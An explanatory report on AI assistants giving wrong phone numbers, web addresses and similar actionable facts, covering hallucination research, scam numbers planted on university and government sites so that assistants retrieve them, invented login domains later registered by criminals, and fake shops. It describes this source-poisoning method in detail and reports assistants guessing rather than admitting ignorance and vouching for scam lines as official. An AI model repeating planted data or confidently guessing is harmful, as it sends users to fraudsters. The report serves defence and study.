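# Raising verification standards for contact details, dosages and other directly actionable facts

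## What directly actionable facts are and why one error is enough

A directly actionable fact is a short, exact piece of information that people act on as given, such as a phone number, a web address or a drug dose, so a single error in it can cause harm. People have long taken such facts from phone books, bank statements, medicine leaflets and lists of search results. Many now ask an AI assistant, which here means any AI system that answers in prose, including chatbots, the AI summaries at the top of search pages, and agents that carry out tasks for a user.

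One proposal for dealing with assistants' mistakes is to raise the verification standard for directly actionable facts, so that an assistant needs more evidence before stating them. Under such a rule, an assistant might summarise a novel from memory but give a bank's phone number only after finding it on the bank's own website.

### The main kinds

| Kind | What the user does with it | What one error can do | What settles whether it is right |
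|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number of a business | Dials it | Connects the user to a stranger or an impostor | The company's own contact page |
| Login or shop address | Opens it and types a password or card number | Hands the password or card to someone else | The company's own record of its addresses |
| Payment details | Sends money | Sends the money to the wrong account | The payee's own invoice or account page |
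| Online pharmacy | Orders medicine | Brings a fake or unsafe drug | A regulator's list of licensed pharmacies |
| Dose | Swallows it or gives it to a child | Poisons the patient or leaves the illness untreated | The approved label, or the prescriber |
| Emergency or crisis line | Dials it in danger | Costs minutes, or reaches nobody | The service's own page for the user's country |
| Voting place or date | Turns up, or posts a form | Loses the vote | The local election office |

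Most entries in the last column are official sources, meaning pages or records that the party concerned controls. For the pharmacy row, the licence has to be checked in a register instead, a list that a regulator or accrediting body keeps, because an illegal seller can also claim a licence on its own website.

Whether an item is directly actionable depends more on how someone is about to use it than on its form. A polling date is directly actionable for someone who has not yet voted, but it is ordinary history in an essay about 1997. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that US registration deadlines and polling places differ by state, county and precinct and change with every election cycle, so an answer can be right for one voter and wrong for another a few streets away. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for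 the US broadcaster NPR, just before the midterm elections, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong.

### A wrong digit and a wrong date

If an assistant writes a school essay on the French Revolution and dates the fall of the Bastille to 1798 instead of 1789, the essay is only slightly worse. The mistake clashes with the essay's other dates, a teacher will probably mark it, and a reader who misses it still learns roughly why the crowd stormed the fortress. But if the assistant swaps two digits in a bank's support number, the customer doesn't reach the bank, even if everything else in the answer is right. A test that only counts right and wrong answers would treat both errors the same. Five properties of the phone number make an error in it more serious.

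People use directly actionable facts, such as phone numbers and dosages, exactly as given. An argument with one weak step can still be useful, but a phone number with one wrong digit is useless and may well belong to someone else. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes how Fernando, a Spanish engineer, received at least eight calls and messages meant for businesses between August and October 2026. One woman wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, another asked the price of a gynaecological laser treatment, and someone rang about an order of mangoes. Where Fernando could trace the mistake, it came mostly from Google's Gemini Flash model and once from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Nobody in the story was a criminal, but a woman still sent intimate medical details, with her name and photograph, to a stranger.

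Users also usually can't see the error, because they ask for a number they don't know and a wrong one looks just like a right one. When Futurism tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by posing as a person threatening suicide, the crisis-line numbers Rufus gave were frequently wrong. Some had the wrong number of digits, which a calm reader might notice but a person in crisis is unlikely to. A genuine number that is useless to the person who asked is harder to catch. Scienceline described a study of 29 chatbots in which 23 suggested that a user at risk of suicide seek emergency care, and 18 of those 23 first gave numbers for services in a different country.

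People can act on a directly actionable fact immediately, with no one else checking it first. A wrong phone number can do harm as soon as someone dials it, whereas a bad plan to remortgage a house must first get past a lender. *A Coinbase user thought he called customer support* (Roberts, 2024) describes a man in his sixties who looked up the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on Google, rang the support number he saw, and lost $100,000 in 20 minutes. The number came from a search advertisement, so the case is evidence of how fast harm can follow, but not of how often assistants cause it. Agents shorten the path further, because the user may never see an address that the software looks up and uses to pay a bill.

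The harm is hard to undo, though some kinds are harder to undo than others. A bank can often reverse a card payment but is much less likely to recover a cryptocurrency transfer. A swallowed dose usually can't be taken back, and a voter who goes to the wrong polling place just before polls close may not be able to vote until the next election.

Finally, someone profits from errors in some kinds of facts. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, reported that fake call-centre numbers were costing travellers thousands of dollars. Nobody earns money from a wrong crisis line number, and probably very few people do from a wrong dose. Accidental errors occur wherever the model is weak, but fraudsters target questions that many people ask and switch to others when a defence starts to work, so last month's rate of fraudulent errors is a poor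 guide to next month's.

### Recall and retrieval

An assistant can produce a phone number by recall or by retrieval, and each method typically goes wrong in its own way. Training on a huge body of text adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. In recall, the model generates the digits from these parameters without consulting any document. In retrieval, software searches the web and passes the text of some pages to the model, which writes its answer from them.

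When a model relies on recall, it tends to invent facts that have no source. This is commonly called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) traced much of it to "arbitrary facts", which follow no pattern. A model that has seen enough English can work out the spelling or plural of an unfamiliar word, but it can't work out your birthday from other people's. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

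Their mathematical result concerns a base model, which is a model after the first stage of training and before developers tune it into an assistant. With probability of at least 99%, its error rate on arbitrary facts satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies. With a lot of data and a well-calibrated model, the last two terms are small, so the error rate is at least about the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

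Phone numbers fit this picture fairly well. The term 2/|E| is about half a percentage point for a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers, and close to zero for seven unpredictable digits, which have nearly ten million. The fit isn't perfect because the theorem assumes that answers are random and independent, while area codes and number lengths follow patterns. A model can learn those patterns, which would explain why an invented number so often has the right shape. Kalai and colleagues also note that large models seldom err on facts that appear often, so a national emergency number is much safer to recall than the WhatsApp contact of a small pharmacy.

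A model could avoid all these errors by admitting ignorance. According to Kalai and colleagues, most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Models tuned to do well on such tests learn to guess, because even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

Retrieval reduces the need to guess because the model can find the number on a page, but that page may be out of date. The marketing agency Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* covered 178 prompts about brands across seven AI models, and 59% of the sources the models cited were third-party sites, where old numbers can linger. The 36% figure deserves some caution. It comes from a 64% match with the brands' own customer service pages, yet the agency puts its least accurate model at 68%, so the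 two percentages must have been calculated on different bases. A company may also have working numbers that its main support page omits.

Or the page may contain a planted fact, a false item that someone put on the web so that search engines or assistants would repeat it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) examined ten AI search platforms and found that their citations clustered on a recurring set of websites, many of which let anyone with an ordinary account publish. In controlled experiments, material the researchers placed on such sites could appear in both the citations and the text of answers.

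Retrieval can also go wrong when every number on the page is genuine. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) deals with research papers written by AI agents, which may attach a real result to the wrong quantity. When many records contain similar values, the hard part is establishing which record a claim refers to. A contact page that lists sales, fraud and cancellation lines for a dozen countries poses much the same problem.

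In practice, the two routes mix within one answer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that answers combined material from cited pages, material from uncited search results, and claims supported by neither, which probably came from recall. The unsupported claims scored poorly on factuality. For ChatGPT, claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, only slightly higher than the 3.33 for claims that rested on uncited search results.

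The user sees none of this, and even specialists can struggle to reconstruct it. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* summarised two expert guesses about Fernando's case. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thought the number might once have appeared on commercial pages that became part of the models' data, which would make it an outdated fact that the models recalled. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, suggested that the models had generated it with no business listing behind it, because they don't pick digits perfectly at random and may favour certain combinations. Google also mentioned a possible hallucination. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing, which is consistent with an invented number but doesn't prove it was invented. The difference matters for any rule about sourcing, because requiring a source would stop an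 invented number but not a planted one, which already has a source.

### What a citation shows

Many assistants attach links to their answers. A link shows, at best, where an item came from, though it looks like proof. Whether the cited page contains the item and whether the page is reliable are separate questions, and *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a separate line of research on each.

A cited page often does not contain the fact it is cited for. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and compared the statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, with the pages they cited. They estimated that the cited page supported 56.7% of the cited statements, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked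 whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was on none of the cited pages.

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written and found no relation between accuracy and the share of supported statements (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, against 39.2% for those with citations. The model may have answered largely from memory and found matching links afterwards, or the pages may have been out of date. It isn't possible to tell which from the study. The result doesn't apply directly to phone numbers, because the overviews lost most of their accuracy points for omissions, which a citation can't reveal. Finding a phone number on the company's own current page is nearly enough to confirm it.

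Frequent citation is not a sign of quality either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models told to cite their sources gave at least one link in 84.7% to 98.3% of responses, but the models that cited more often were not consistently more accurate.

Planted facts show most clearly the limit of checking an answer only against the page it cites. A scammer's number passes that check because the scammer put it on the page. Knowing who controls the page helps. If there is no official source, agreement between independent sources is some evidence, provided they did not copy the item from each other or from a common origin. Five directories that took a number from the same old listing count as one source. A careful user could check all this, but Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who get an AI Overview rarely check it against its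 sources.

### Who should do the checking

The central question is whether an assistant should have to source directly actionable facts more strictly than the rest of its answer.

Some would require an official source or a register for directly actionable facts, while leaving ordinary prose under looser rules. One precedent is Google's conventional search ranking, which already applies particularly strict criteria to health information. Another is OpenAI's decision, described in the newsletter Anchor Change, to treat election information as a distinct, high-risk category and take voting places and deadlines from the organisation Democracy Works instead of relying on the model's memory alone.

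Others would hold every factual claim to one high standard, because sorting claims by the harm they might do is difficult and error-prone. Kalai and colleagues mention this difficulty when discussing how tests should penalise wrong answers. They write that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but that this is "impractical" because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

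The remaining position is that assistants should answer plainly and users should do the checking. Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* accordingly advises users to ignore contact details in AI Overviews and take the number from the company's own website. Who is liable when users don't check is already in dispute. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported that chatbots and AI search were directing consumers to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. After Meta's assistant confirmed a scammer's number as a genuine Meta support line, the software developer Willison (2024) argued that some users will misunderstand how far to trust a chatbot's answer, no matter how many disclaimers a company adds.

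## How scammers' phone numbers get into assistants' answers

Most planted phone numbers serve tech-support and customer-support scams, which are older than AI assistants. In these scams, a criminal poses as a company's help desk and uses the call to get money, card details or control of a computer. Some of these criminals call their victims, but others wait for victims to call, so they need their own number to appear where people look for the company's real one.

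### What happens on the call

People who call a help desk already have a problem and expect security questions, so a request that would alarm them coming from a stranger sounds routine. *How Online Searches Fuel Tech Support Scams*, published by AARP, the US organisation for older people, describes how Gus Carcione, a 75-year-old Californian, saw an odd Amazon Prime charge on his card, searched Google for Amazon's number and called the one he found. The person who answered offered to remove the charge if he read out his card number, then asked for his Social Security number. When Carcione balked, the scammer suggested that he buy $150 of gift cards and read out the codes, promising to reimburse him. He did, and was then told that the transfer had failed. When he went back to the shop for more cards, a clerk warned him.

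Anyone who has the code on a gift card can spend it, and the buyer has little chance of getting the money back. Scammers can also collect twice by claiming that the first payment failed. A Houston man who thought he had reached United Airlines bought a $1,200 ticket to Las Vegas with gift cards, then bought a second one when told the first payment had failed.

Other callers lose far more through their bank accounts. The scammer may ask the victim to install software that lets a technician see and operate the computer remotely. The request is plausible because genuine help desks use such software, but it can give a criminal access to everything the victim is logged in to. In a report to Congress, the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2025), described an older person who rang a number in a fake email about a Norton security subscription. The scammers quickly took over the person's account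 and wired $50,000 out of it. Another older person rang a "Microsoft Help Desk" number from a pop-up window, was told of an unauthorised transaction, and was talked into wiring $49,500 to a fraudulent account. Both victims reported the fraud fast enough for an FBI team to have the receiving bank freeze the full sum. They got the numbers from an email and a pop-up, but a scammer's number from an assistant leads to the same kind of call.

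### How much people lose

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $2.13 billion in losses from tech-support and customer-support scams in 2025, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Only investment fraud and the hijacking or imitation of business email cost more.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37,560 | $925 million | $24,600 |
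| 2024 | 36,002 | $1.46 billion | $40,700 |
| 2025 | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |

Complaints rose by 27% in two years, while losses more than doubled. A few very large losses pull the average above what a typical victim loses. In 2025, for example, the FBI received about 725 complaints about tech-support and government-impersonation scams in which victims handed cash or gold to couriers, with losses of about $430,000 each. Complainants who gave an age under 60 account for about $712 million of the 2025 total, and the rest came from people of 60 or over and people who gave no age.

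The FTC keeps its own complaint database and categorizes fraud differently from the FBI, so the two agencies' figures can't simply be added together or compared. In 2024, the FTC recorded $159 million in losses to tech-support scams among people aged 60 and over, who were five times as likely as younger people to report losing money this way. For 2025, the FTC (2026) reported nearly $1 billion in losses to criminals who impersonated businesses, with bank impersonators taking the most, and it named search engine results as one of the ways imposters reach people. Both agencies' figures leave out most fraud because, as the FTC notes, people never report the vast majority of it.

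None of these totals shows how many victims got the scammer's number from an assistant. The FBI labeled 22,364 complaints of all kinds as AI-related in 2025, but it discusses them under the heading of AI used in cybercrime, which is mostly a different matter from a chatbot repeating a scammer's number. The losses do show how much money a false support line can bring in, and therefore how much effort planting one is worth to scammers.

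### Search ads and fake support pages

Before assistants, scammers could buy ads at the top of search results. According to AARP, they worded the ads to appear when people searched for a company's customer service, and although search companies removed them as fast as they could, the ads stayed up long enough to deceive many people. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, told AARP that people looking for a support number are in a hurry and take the first one they see. He added that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa could give out scammers' numbers too, so it is not new for a machine to read out a single false number.

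AARP's fraud specialist Amy Nofziger linked the rise of these scams to the disappearance of phone books. Phone book publishers generally worked from telephone companies' records of who held each line, but nobody checks those records when a search engine shows an advertisement or a web page with a number on it.

Scammers can also get into the unpaid search results by building pages that rank highly for the right searches, a practice known as search engine poisoning. In *Engine Fault*, an investigation for the security company Cyjax, Woodard (2025) found more than 150 fake support pages impersonating 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa. Airlines suit this fraud well because their customers are often in a hurry and changing a ticket often costs money, so a traveller isn't surprised to be asked for a card number over the phone.

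### From a hijacked website to an AI summary

A planted number reaches an assistant in much the same way. The scammer puts a document containing the number on a website that people trust and spreads copies to other sites. Search engines index the copies, and assistants retrieve some of them when a user asks how to reach the company. The scammer doesn't need to tamper with the model. *Dark Sourcery*, a study by Israeli researchers, stresses that attackers instead poison the sources that AI systems consult, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), a Russian-language news report.

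In July 2025, *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*, from the security company ZeroFox, documented the first steps. When ZeroFox staff searched for a way to contact a travel business, one of the top results was a PDF on the University of Michigan's file-sharing drive that gave false contact details. They then found dozens of similar PDFs on the drive, all less than a day old, for companies in several industries. They found others on the sites of several more universities and of Pennsylvania's gambling regulator.

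Couch-Friedman describes scammers hacking the websites of universities, charities, religious institutions, museums and government bodies, then publishing PDFs there that Google's software can find but the site's administrators don't notice. Scammers may not always need to hack a site. ZeroFox advises universities and agencies to require a login or block automated uploads, which suggests that some of them let almost anyone add a file.

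The copies then spread to places where anyone can post. ZeroFox found the false contact details in comments on Goodreads, a book review site, and in long lists of links on Pastebin, a text-sharing site. Aurascape, another security company, reported in December 2025 that scammers were also using YouTube video descriptions, Yelp reviews and popular blogs.

ZeroFox gives two reasons why assistants repeat scammers' phone numbers. One is that systems such as Gemini and Copilot score a source partly by its domain and tend to rate .gov and .edu addresses highly. The other is that a number that appears in many places looks well established. These are the company's assessments, and it did not run an experiment that changed only the domain. If they are right, two sensible-sounding rules, favoring official domains and favoring widely repeated information, fail when users ask for phone numbers.

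A rule that favours reputable websites fails because reputation in one field is irrelevant in another. The University of Michigan is a good source for its own term dates but has no particular knowledge of an airline's phone number. ZeroFox and Aurascape name universities, public bodies, blogs, forums and review sites as hosts of scammers' numbers. Requiring assistants to take an airline's number from the airline's own contact page would have excluded all of these sites. This requirement would not protect users if scammers broke into the airline's site, but that is presumably harder than uploading a PDF to a university drive.

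A rule that requires several sources fails because one person can create all of them, on domains that look unrelated. Dan Lasker, one of the Dark Sourcery researchers, told Globes that people fully trust a number when an AI system presents it as fact and several sources back it up. Anyone who searches for such a number to check it is likely to find the same planted pages.

### What the assistants answered

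When Aurascape's researchers asked an assistant for Emirates' official reservations number, it gave a scam call centre's number and labelled it the official hotline. A separate question about booking with British Airways produced the same number, described as "commonly used". Two competing airlines are unlikely to share a reservations line, so software that compared answers across companies could have flagged the number. Google's AI Overviews returned several fraudulent numbers for Emirates, along with booking instructions.

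In several tests, the assistant gave the airline's real contact details even though it had drawn on pages that also contained scam numbers. It might not pick the right number next time. Counting wrong answers therefore underestimates how often an assistant reads planted material. Qi Deng, Aurascape's lead researcher on the study, predicted that more of this material would eventually leak into answers.

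Aurascape believed it had found the first real campaign of this kind, though ZeroFox had described something very similar five months earlier. Both companies sell security products and benefit when customers worry about a new threat, so an outside check is useful. Gizmodo did some quick testing after Aurascape's report and could not get an assistant to produce a fake number. Perplexity, the AI search service that had given the false Emirates number in Aurascape's tests, now declined to give any number for the airline. It said that the numbers online conflicted and that many belonged to third-party agencies, and it sent the reporter to the Emirates website. This kind of answer, which points the user to the official source instead of stating the fact, is a referral.

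The problem persisted in September 2026, when Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz published the Dark Sourcery study. They had built a system to find planted contact details, and Globes reported that it had detected active attacks aimed at 374 well-known brands, mainly airlines such as Delta, Lufthansa and Qatar Airways, the travel platforms Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and banks such as Chase and Wells Fargo. Thousands of new posts were appearing every day on government, university and social media sites. Removing a post often achieved little because archived copies stayed online and assistants continued to draw on them.

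The call centres in this study were subtler than Carcione's scammer. They sounded professional and offered to do what the caller wanted, such as changing a flight, but charged far more than the official rate. According to NEWSru.co.il, others went on to demand card details. A traveller who overpays but gets a usable ticket may never realise that the agent didn't work for the airline, and so never report the fraud. Official statistics therefore probably understate losses from this version of the scam in particular.

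The figure of 374 is the number of brands that scammers were targeting. It doesn't measure how many brands an assistant gave a false number for, or how often assistants make this error. NEWSru.co.il reports only that ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews can present a fraudulent number in some cases. Most of the security teams that the researchers contacted at affected companies replied that nobody had breached their internal systems, so the problem was neither their responsibility nor something they could fix.

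The rate is hard to establish partly because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time. OpenAI closed the researchers' report for that reason, while Google classed the issue as outside its reward programme for security flaws. A failed attempt to reproduce the error is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose a false number appears in one of every 500 answers to a certain question. A tester who asks 20 times has about a 4% chance of seeing it, but if 100,000 customers ask, about 200 will get the scammer's number. Gizmodo's quick test is consistent with a rate like that, and also with a defence that had started to work.

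### The traveller who called Swiss

Couch-Friedman, who takes up travellers' complaints for the website The Points Guy, describes how a careful person ended up ringing a number from a search. Marcia Hannon and five other travellers, all in their seventies and eighties, were flying from Boston to Geneva via Zurich. Swiss International Air Lines changed one of the flights, leaving the group too little time to make the connection, and Hannon took on rebooking everyone.

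She tried the official channels first. The phone number on the group's tickets no longer worked. The chat window on the airline's website showed 47 people ahead of her, and after more than an hour her place in the queue had not changed. She found no other contact details on the site, so she turned to Google.

When Hannon called the number that Google displayed, a man answered immediately. He said he would change the tickets and refund the old ones, and only needed her to sign a credit card authorisation form. The form came in an email that had the Swiss logo and seemed to be from the airline. She signed and returned it. Moments later, American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from a merchant called WHOP, which she later learned was a digital marketplace with no connection to Swiss. She hung up and reported the fraud.

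Hannon approved the charge, but luckily American Express had already flagged it as suspicious and declined it. Couch-Friedman writes that banks and card companies are becoming less willing to refund fraudulent charges, so another traveller in her position may have to bear the loss.

It is unclear whether an AI feature supplied the number in this case. Couch-Friedman presents the case in an article about scammers fooling Google's AI features, but her account of the call mentions only that Google displayed the number, which could have appeared in an AI summary or an ordinary search result. The case is stronger evidence about referrals. The usual advice, which Perplexity also gave to Gizmodo, is to get the number from the company's own website, but Hannon had already tried the website and the number on her ticket. Sending her back to the Swiss homepage would have protected her from the scammer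 but brought her no closer to a new ticket, and she might well have kept searching. A referral works best when it leads to a contact page with a number that someone answers, and an assistant can't supply that if the company doesn't.

### How often the numbers match

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, made one of the few attempts to measure how often assistants give wrong phone numbers, after a Reddit post showed ChatGPT giving a scam number for Chase Bank. The agency's founder, Wil Reynolds, first asked six AI systems for its own contact details. Four gave a phone number, and only one of those was right. The sample is tiny, but a marketing agency's phone number probably appears on far fewer pages than a big bank's, so it is the sort of fact a model would be expected to get wrong.

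The larger test used 178 prompts and covered ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Meta's assistant, Gemini, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The seven systems gave a number 91% of the time. When they didn't, they typically said that they lacked current information or that the company had no phone support, or they sent the user to the company's website. They gave numbers most often for some of the industries that scammers favour, including in 99% of answers about airlines and 95% of answers about banks.

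Seer then compared the numbers with three different reference sources.

| Compared with | Share that matched |
|---|---|
| The page the assistant cited | 93% |
| The company's customer service pages | 64% |
| The company's Google Business Profile | 27% |

Measured accuracy ranged from 27% to 93% depending on the reference used. Seer suggests that the Business Profile gave the lowest figure because it tends to list a corporate office instead of a customer service line. The gap between the other two figures suggests that most of the wrong numbers were not invented. Invented numbers would have been missing from both the cited pages and the companies' own pages, so the two figures would have been close.

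As a rough calculation, suppose both percentages describe the same 100 answers. Then 36 of the numbers are not on the company's customer service pages, but only 7 are not on the cited page. Even if all 7 are among the 36, the other 29 appear on a page the assistant cited, so at least four-fifths of the mismatches would be accurate copies. The true share may be lower, because Seer could check a citation only where an answer had one. A number invented without a citation would count among the 36 but not among the 7.

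Even with that allowance, a rule that required any source would have caught few of these mismatches. Requiring the company's own page would, by definition, have caught all 36, but it would also have blocked some numbers that work.

For example, Seer found that an AI Overview gave one number for the hotel group IHG, that a chatbot might give another from the complaints site Pissed Consumer, and that IHG's own website listed several, divided by country. All of them may lead to IHG. A number that doesn't match a service page can belong to a scammer, but it can also be out of date, meant for another country or department, or missing from the page. Seer did not report how many of its mismatches were of each kind, so the 36% doesn't show what share of answers send people to criminals, and that share could be very small.

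The scores for individual systems, from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini, also don't fit the overall 64%, and the agency doesn't explain why. It sells services that help companies influence what AI systems say about them, which gives it a reason to present the problem as serious and fixable.

Gemini was more accurate than ChatGPT in the test even though it relied more heavily on GetHuman, a third-party directory of customer service numbers, which suggests that third-party pages are not always the problem. Both assistants took about 64% of their citations from brand-owned sources, but Gemini cited about twice as many sources per answer, 7.5 against 3.5. The extra pages may have helped it spot an outlier, though two systems are too few to tell. More pages would help much less if a scammer had planted the same number on most of them.

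### Private numbers given out for businesses

A wrong number can also cause trouble when no scammer is involved. Fernando, the Spanish engineer, kept hearing from other people's customers. When he told the woman who wanted a pharmacy refund that he didn't work there, she sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash listed his number as the pharmacy's. Radar Digital reports that he later heard from people who wanted a used bicycle or a car wash, and from a Russian man whom ChatGPT had referred to him about a job as a restaurant cook.

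Each of these mistakes looks minor, and none would appear in the FBI's figures. The woman still had no refund, the cook had not reached the restaurant, and Fernando had to deal with strangers' problems. If the number had belonged to a scammer, a customer expecting a refund would have been an easy target, because a request for her card details would have seemed normal.

A defence that looks only for criminals would not help here, because Fernando's number would not be on a list of known scam lines and an ordinary Google search finds no fraudulent page to remove. He has had the line since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him. If he is right, the number may once have been correct for some business, though it is unlikely to have belonged to a pharmacy, a restaurant and a car wash at the same time. Checking the number against the pharmacy's own contact page would have exposed the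 error whatever its origin.

Linda Petrini, the AI safety researcher, pointed out that he can ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number under the European Union's data protection law. He would have to ask each company whose assistant gives it out, and he learns which ones do only when a stranger calls and explains. He told *El País* that his biggest worry is not knowing who else might be given his number.

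## Wrong web addresses for logins and shops

A scammer using a false phone number has to persuade each caller to hand over money, but a false web address can lead to a fake login page or shop that collects passwords or card numbers from visitors without any conversation. An assistant can also make up a web address that a criminal later takes over, whereas a scammer has to plant a false phone number before an assistant can repeat it.

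### How an invented address becomes dangerous

The domain, the name that a person or company registers for a yearly fee, is the most important part of a web address for safety. Without breaking in, only the owner can put prefixes such as "login" or "billing" in front of the domain or add pages behind it. But anyone can register a domain that has no owner yet, even if it contains the name of somebody else's bank.

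Companies often form domains by joining their name to a word such as "business" or to a country code, so a model that has no record of a bank's real address can easily produce one that looks right. If nobody owns the invented domain, the user just gets an error page. But a criminal can later register it and put a copy of the bank's website there, so a tester's finding that the address is a dead link can be out of date within a week.

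Security filters are poorly suited to catching such a site because they mostly block addresses that people have reported or that have appeared in earlier attacks, and a newly registered domain has no such record. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this a "zero-reputation bypass". Some criminals delay detection further by showing harmless content to automated scanners and the fake page only to human visitors.

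### Netcraft's login test

Netcraft, a company that finds and removes phishing sites (fake pages built to steal passwords and card details), made an early measurement in 2025. Its researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands in finance, retail, technology and utilities. They used ordinary questions, including one from a user who had lost a bookmark. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the answers contained 131 different hostnames (a domain plus any prefix) across 97 domains.

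Of those 97 domains, 64 belonged to the right brand and 5 to unrelated businesses. The other 28 were unregistered, empty or parked (owned by someone who had put up only a placeholder). So 33 domains, or 34%, did not belong to the right brand.

Netcraft's count doesn't support its conclusion that over a third of users could end up on a site that doesn't belong to the brand, because the count includes each domain only once, however often the model named it. If a model gave a bank's real address in 19 answers out of 20 and an invented one in the twentieth, half of the domains for that bank would be wrong, but only 5% of the answers. None of the 33 domains was a working scam at the time, so the risk lay in what might happen to the 28 inactive ones.

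Assistants that search the web can also return fake pages that already exist. When a user asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link was a phishing page and the bank's real site was further down. Someone had built the fake page with Google's free website builder, so it was on a Google domain. A filter that rated the domain would have rated the page highly, because Google's domain is one of the most trusted on the web, but checking whether Wells Fargo controlled the page would have exposed the fake.

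### Phantom squatting

Netcraft thought it impractical for brands to register invented domains in advance, because models will always make up new ones. A much larger 2026 study by Unit 42 suggests that models repeat themselves more than Netcraft assumed. If a model keeps inventing the same domain, a criminal can find it by asking the model, then register it. Unit 42 calls this phantom squatting.

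The team built a system that did the same thing for defence. One program researched 913 brands and wrote 685,339 prompts that mentioned their real products. The prompts exploited known weaknesses of language models, such as a tendency to accept a false premise. A second program sent them to two small, cheap models released in April and June 2025, at three randomness settings. The team ignored answers without an address, then compared the addresses in the rest with databases of known threats, examined any live pages, and checked whether each site's owner matched the brand. Unregistered domains went on a watchlist, and the system raised an alert when someone registered one.

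The models produced 2.1 million different addresses. About 37% of them, or 809,455, did not exist, and 13,229 (0.61%) were confirmed as malicious. Most of the malicious ones involved malware, while phishing made up 16%, or about one in every thousand addresses overall. These rates are a poor measure of how often an ordinary question goes wrong, since the prompts were written to provoke mistakes and the count leaves out every answer amounting to "I don't know".

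The 37% also mixes inventions that carry very different risks.

| What the model invented | Share of non-existent addresses | Who could put a page there |
|---|---|---|
| A page on a real domain | 49.7% | The domain's owner |
| A prefix on a real domain | 39.5% | The domain's owner |
| The domain itself | 10.8% | Anyone who registers it |

On these figures, about nine in ten of the non-existent addresses are dead links that a stranger could not take over. But Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, while the table's last row amounts to roughly 88,000 addresses, each with only one domain. The team may have sorted addresses by form, so that an invented prefix on an invented domain, as in one of its examples, counted in the second row. If so, 10.8% is too low, and criminals may be able to register about 250,000 domains.

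Making the models less random did not solve the problem. At the lowest randomness setting, 34.6% of addresses did not exist, compared with 32.5% at the middle setting and 43.1% at the highest. Low randomness makes a model stick to its most likely answer, but that answer is still a guess if the model hasn't learned the address. A repeated guess is also more useful to a criminal, because more users will receive it.

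Unit 42 reports that criminals registered some of the predicted domains 18 to 51 days after its system first produced them. On 8 March 2026, both models, at every setting, gave addresses on a domain that resembled the online marketplace of a national postal service. On 31 March someone registered it and opened a copy of the marketplace that collected card details and identity document data. The operator could also relay the one-time codes victims typed in. In the 51-day case, a copy of another postal service's site offered a malicious Android app and claimed more than 2 million users.

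These cases show that models can predict names that criminals will use, but not that the criminals got the names from a model or that any victim arrived through an assistant. The fake marketplace's creator built it with an AI coding assistant, and Unit 42 argues that attacker and researchers reached the domain by the same mechanism. But a fraudster can think of adding "login" or "app" to a brand name without help, and a watchlist of 250,000 plausible names would probably contain a few future scam sites anyway. The study describes only six cases individually. In one, a fake site for a bank in the United Arab Emirates, the criminal had registered the domain 11 months before the models generated it.

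The origin of the name makes no difference to a user who follows the address, but brands may benefit from being able to predict it. The 250,000 domains average about 270 for each of the 913 brands. If a domain costs $10 a year, a brand could buy all of its domains for about $2,700 a year, which is little for a bank and a lot for a small shop. This would cover only the names these two models invented, so Netcraft's objection is still partly valid. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Netcraft sells monitoring and removal of fake sites, and Palo Alto Networks sells web filters and other products the study recommends.

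### Counterfeit and cloned shops

Many fake shops are already open when an assistant finds them. In September 2026, Podqi, which sells anti-counterfeiting services to brands, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes ordinary shopping questions from the test, such as whether a brand ships internationally. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

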